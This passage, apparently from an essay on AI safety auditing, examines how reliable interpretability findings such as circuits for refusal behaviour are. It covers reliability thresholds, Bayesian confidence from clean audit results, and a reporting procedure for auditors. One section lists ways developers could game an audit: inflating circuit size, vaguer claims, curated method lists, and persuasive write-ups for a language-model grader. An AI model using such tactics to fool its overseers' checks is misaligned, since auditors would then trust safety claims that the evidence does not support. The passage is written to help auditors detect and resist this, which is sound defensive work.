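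A Jaccard index can be converted to a reliability coefficient in the special case where two small circuits of equal size come from a large graph, because the reliability of edge membership is then almost the same as the share of edges they have in common. A Jaccard index of 0.8 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.89, close to Nunnally's minimum for decisions about individuals. His lower standard of 0.70 corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.54. But the bootstrap figure is calculated with the method held fixed, so reaching 0.8 on resampled data may be a much weaker result than it looks.

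A modal share of 0.8 is also less demanding than it sounds, because two specifications chosen at random would agree only 64–68% of the time, depending on how the remaining 20% divide among other statements. Evidence that just met Mahale's loosest tolerance would have a flip rate of about a third. Mahale counted a flip rate above 20% as unstable, and staying below that requires a modal share of about 0.89.

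### How to pass without better evidence

Circuit size is probably the easiest thing to exploit. Two random circuits reach an average Jaccard index of 0.8 if each contains 89% of the available edges. Only 464 of the graph's 32,491 edges ever appeared in Méloux and colleagues' 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task, so a method that picked 413 of those 464 at random would pass. Large circuits also pass Mahale's rule, because every circuit of 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. Very small circuits can pass too, as the one-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement did with a perfect score. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the circuit size in advance, correcting for chance and requiring a minimum faithfulness.

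A developer can also raise the modal share by making the statement vaguer. In Mahale's data, dropping circuit size from the statement raised the modal share from 0.41 to 0.48, and a statement with only two possible answers reached 0.73. A statement that fits every possible circuit would have a modal share of 1 whatever the experiment found. The auditor should therefore ask which results would have contradicted the statement.

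A developer could also manipulate the result by choosing which options to list. Citations can show that each listed option is defensible, but not that the list includes the options that would produce disagreement. A developer could run the full grid in private and then declare only the options that agree. Adding many close variants of one method could have a similar effect, as could choosing a metric that excludes conflicting circuits, because specifications that produce no circuit drop out of the calculation. To guard against this, the auditor can require the list before the runs begin and add options to it.

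Reliability coefficients have a similar weakness. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, showed that alpha, a common estimate of internal consistency, rises with the length of a test. Adding prompts from one template would raise a circuit's coefficient in the same way, but the extra precision would apply only to that template.

Faithfulness scores are not a complete safeguard. Mahale cites a study by Hsia and colleagues that found ways to inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two of the metrics in the grid, without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. If a language model marks a checklist from a written account, a developer may also gain marks by describing the tests more persuasively, so the auditor needs the code and data as well as the account.

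### A bar based on measurement error

Nunnally justified the 0.90 standard by the size of the error in an individual score. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement is 0.45 standard deviations of the measured scores at a reliability of 0.80, and 0.32 at 0.90. Halving the error requires cutting the unreliable share of the variance to a quarter of its original size, for example by raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.95.

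Suppose a regulator sets a minimum score on some interpretability measure, and a model's true score is half an SD below it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model would still pass 18% of the time at a reliability of 0.7, 13% at 0.8, 6% at 0.9 and 1.3% at 0.95. The regulator can also work backwards. If a model that falls *d* SDs short should pass no more than 5% of the time, then

reliability ≥ 1 − (*d* / 1.64)²

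For a 1% limit, 2.33 replaces 1.64. This gives the following minimum reliabilities:

| True shortfall | At most 5% pass by mistake | At most 1% pass by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 SD | 0.63 | 0.82 |

A universal bar of 0.9 would be stricter than necessary for catching large shortfalls but too lenient for catching small ones.

The calculation must use the absolute coefficient because the regulator's limit is fixed. It also requires several models to estimate the SD. With only one model, the auditor can set the limit in the measure's own units, for example by requiring the circuit's size to be accurate to within 50 edges.

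### Two clean results

Many audits look for a hazard instead of measuring a score. What matters then is how often the method misses a hazard and how often it raises a false alarm. Here is an invented example. Before the audit, there is a 5% chance that a model contains a hidden hazard. The method misses 20% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models. It may help to imagine 10,000 such models:

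| Evidence so far | Hazardous models remaining | Safe models remaining | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| One clean result | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| A second clean result, with independent errors | 20 | 7,695 | 0.26% |
| A second clean result, with the same errors | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |

If the second method makes the same mistakes as the first, it misses the same 100 hazards, so its clean result adds nothing. Agreement is again a poor guide to whether a second method helps, since these two methods agree on every model, while the independent pair agrees on only 81%.

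Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, express the general principle with a formula they take from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The second piece of evidence adds most when it is unlikely given the first alone but likely given both the first and the claim. In the example, C is the claim that the model has no hazard. With independent errors, the ratio on the right-hand side is 0.900/0.892, which raises confidence in the claim from 98.8% to 99.7%. With identical errors, the first result fully determines the second, so the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 98.8%.

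Barrett and colleagues also recommend judging evidence by how much it changes confidence, because a high final figure may come mostly from the starting assumption. For example, if a developer starts with 95% confidence and reports 98.8% after one clean test, the test added only 3.8 percentage points.

The errors of real methods are usually neither fully independent nor identical. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second clean result would lower the probability of a hazard to 0.73%. Rerunning one method can't show how much its errors overlap with another's. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which language models scored emotional-support conversations. Variation between repeated scores from the same judge was 0.095, compared with 1.439 between different judges. The two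 kinds of variation were almost unrelated across 2,565 cases, so a judge's consistency was little evidence that it agreed with the others.

The example also assumes that the auditor knows the miss rate. Suppose the 20% comes from an exercise in which the method missed two of ten planted hazards. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is then about 3% to 56%, so the probability of a hazard after one clean result could be from 0.15% to 3.1%. With 20 misses in 100 planted hazards, that probability range narrows to 0.7–1.7%. Both ranges also assume that natural hazards are as easy to find as planted ones. If the method missed 90% of real hazards, a clean result would be just as likely for a hazardous model as for a safe one, and the probability would stay at 5%.

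To support a claim that a hazard is absent, an auditor with a limited budget should test the method on planted hazards and use a second, different kind of method before repeating the first. Repetition is still worthwhile if a method finds different hazards on each run.

### Whether to set a minimum at all

One argument against requiring a minimum reliability is that weak evidence can still be useful. A method that missed 60% of hazards would fail most reasonable standards, but one clean result would still lower the probability of a hazard from 5% to 3.4%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence that safety cases can use. Mechanistic evidence is one, and the others include test results, expert judgement, formal methods and data from real use. Excluding a finding because its reliability is 0.75 would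 discard information that the auditor could combine with this other evidence.

An unreliable finding can also lead to a better test. If a doubtful circuit points to one attention head, researchers can disable that head in the full model and measure the effect. The result doesn't depend on whether another team would have found the same circuit. A strict bar might discourage researchers from reporting such leads, or encourage them to exploit the weaknesses described above.

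However, an auditor can't properly weigh a finding without knowing its error rates, and may wrongly assume they are low. A detailed circuit diagram may make this mistake more likely because it looks precise. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) count unreliable evidence among the "defeaters" of a safety case, which are things that weaken or invalidate its claims. They warn that poor documentation of defeaters makes it easier to game an audit and project false confidence.

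These arguments are compatible. Weak evidence is a problem mainly when nobody knows how weak it is. An auditor could require error estimates for every finding in a safety case, but require a minimum level of reliability only for findings that could change the decision. A finding used only to suggest another experiment would need neither.

### What should raise or lower the bar

How reliable a finding must be depends on whether the safety case's conclusion would still hold without it. If it would, modest reliability may be enough. Otherwise the finding needs much stronger support, especially when it is one of several claims that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. Each component needed 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. With 95% for each, overall confidence would be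 only about 70%.

Separate lines of evidence for the same claim lower the reliability bar for each one. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both will fail only 1% of the time. A circuit that backs up behavioural tests therefore doesn't need to be as reliable as one that is the only evidence for a claim, provided the tests and the circuit don't depend on the same prompts or assumptions.

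Confidence figures like these are rough. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the numbers to compare arguments, not as absolute probabilities. A confidence of 99.3% in a claim is a different quantity from a reliability coefficient of 0.993, and an auditor can't convert one into the other.

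The bar should also rise with the potential harm. Suppose a delay would prevent the harm from a hazardous model, and releasing such a model would cost 100 times as much as the delay. Release then makes sense only if the probability of a hazard is below 1 in 100. With the error rates from the audit example, the amount of evidence needed changes as follows:

| Cost of releasing a hazardous model (cost of delay = 1) | Highest acceptable probability | Clean results needed, independent errors | Clean results needed, same errors |
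|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | No number is enough |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 | No number is enough |

One moderately accurate method is enough when the stakes are low, but at higher stakes the auditor needs several methods whose errors are independent, and such methods may not exist. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that going from everyday reliability to aviation's takes vastly more rigour and evidence. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. As of early 2025, frontier AI had no such standard, so developers had to decide for themselves how much rigour was enough.

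Alarming findings can have a lower bar than reassuring ones if the response takes little effort and does little harm. In the audit example, an alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 5% to 30%. Most alarms would still be false (950 from safe models and 400 from hazardous ones), but a 30% chance is plenty to justify more tests. If a second method with independent errors also raised an alarm, the probability would be 77%. A regulator might need still more evidence before withdrawing a widely used model, because withdrawing a safe one would also do considerable harm.

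An auditor who held warnings and clean results to the same reliability bar would risk ignoring useful warnings and accepting clean results that provide very little evidence of safety.

### A reporting procedure

The developer's 400 refusal edges can illustrate how an auditor might put this into practice.

1. **State the claim and the decision.** "These edges produce refusals" is too vague. A testable version would be "if refusals start to fail on requests of these kinds, activity on these 400 edges will change first". The developer should name the model version, the types of request and what will happen if the claim is false. The auditor then sets the largest acceptable error before seeing any results.

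2. **List the facets.** For refusal, these might be the wording of requests, the sample of prompts, the discovery method, the ablation and the analyst. The developer should say which facets are fixed and which stand for a wider range, and the auditor should be able to add options. Anything left out limits the claim.

3. **Run a crossed study.** Every method should run on every dataset, with the size of the circuit fixed in advance. At least one method should be unrelated to the others. If a full crossing costs too much, a smaller crossed study is better than a large one that changes one setting at a time.

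4. **Report the components and their intervals.** The report should show how much of the variance comes from each facet, with confidence intervals. It should also give the number of specifications that produced no circuit, and the share that supports the exact statement the developer wants to make.

5. **Test against controls.** Random circuits of the same size and copies of the model with random weights show whether the method finds anything specific. Planted failures of refusal, mixed with harmless changes, give the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The auditor should choose some of the planted cases, so that the developer can't tune the monitor to them.

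6. **Project how many repetitions the claim needs.** With the variance components from the invented study of edge scores, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take eight methods on ten datasets, and reaching 0.90 would take 27. CircuitKIT offers only 13 methods, most of them closely related, so 0.90 is out of reach for this claim with existing methods.

7. **Narrow the claim if the figure falls short.** As Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out, a developer may be able to hold a weaker claim with more confidence. In this example, the developer could claim only that EAP-IG gives these edges similar scores on new prompts of the same kind, which would not justify relying on the edges to reveal every failure of refusal. The report should also state the risk that remains and what would trigger a new study, two items that Gohar and colleagues include in their documentation criteria. Retraining the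 model would be an obvious trigger, and so would a failure of refusal that the monitor missed.
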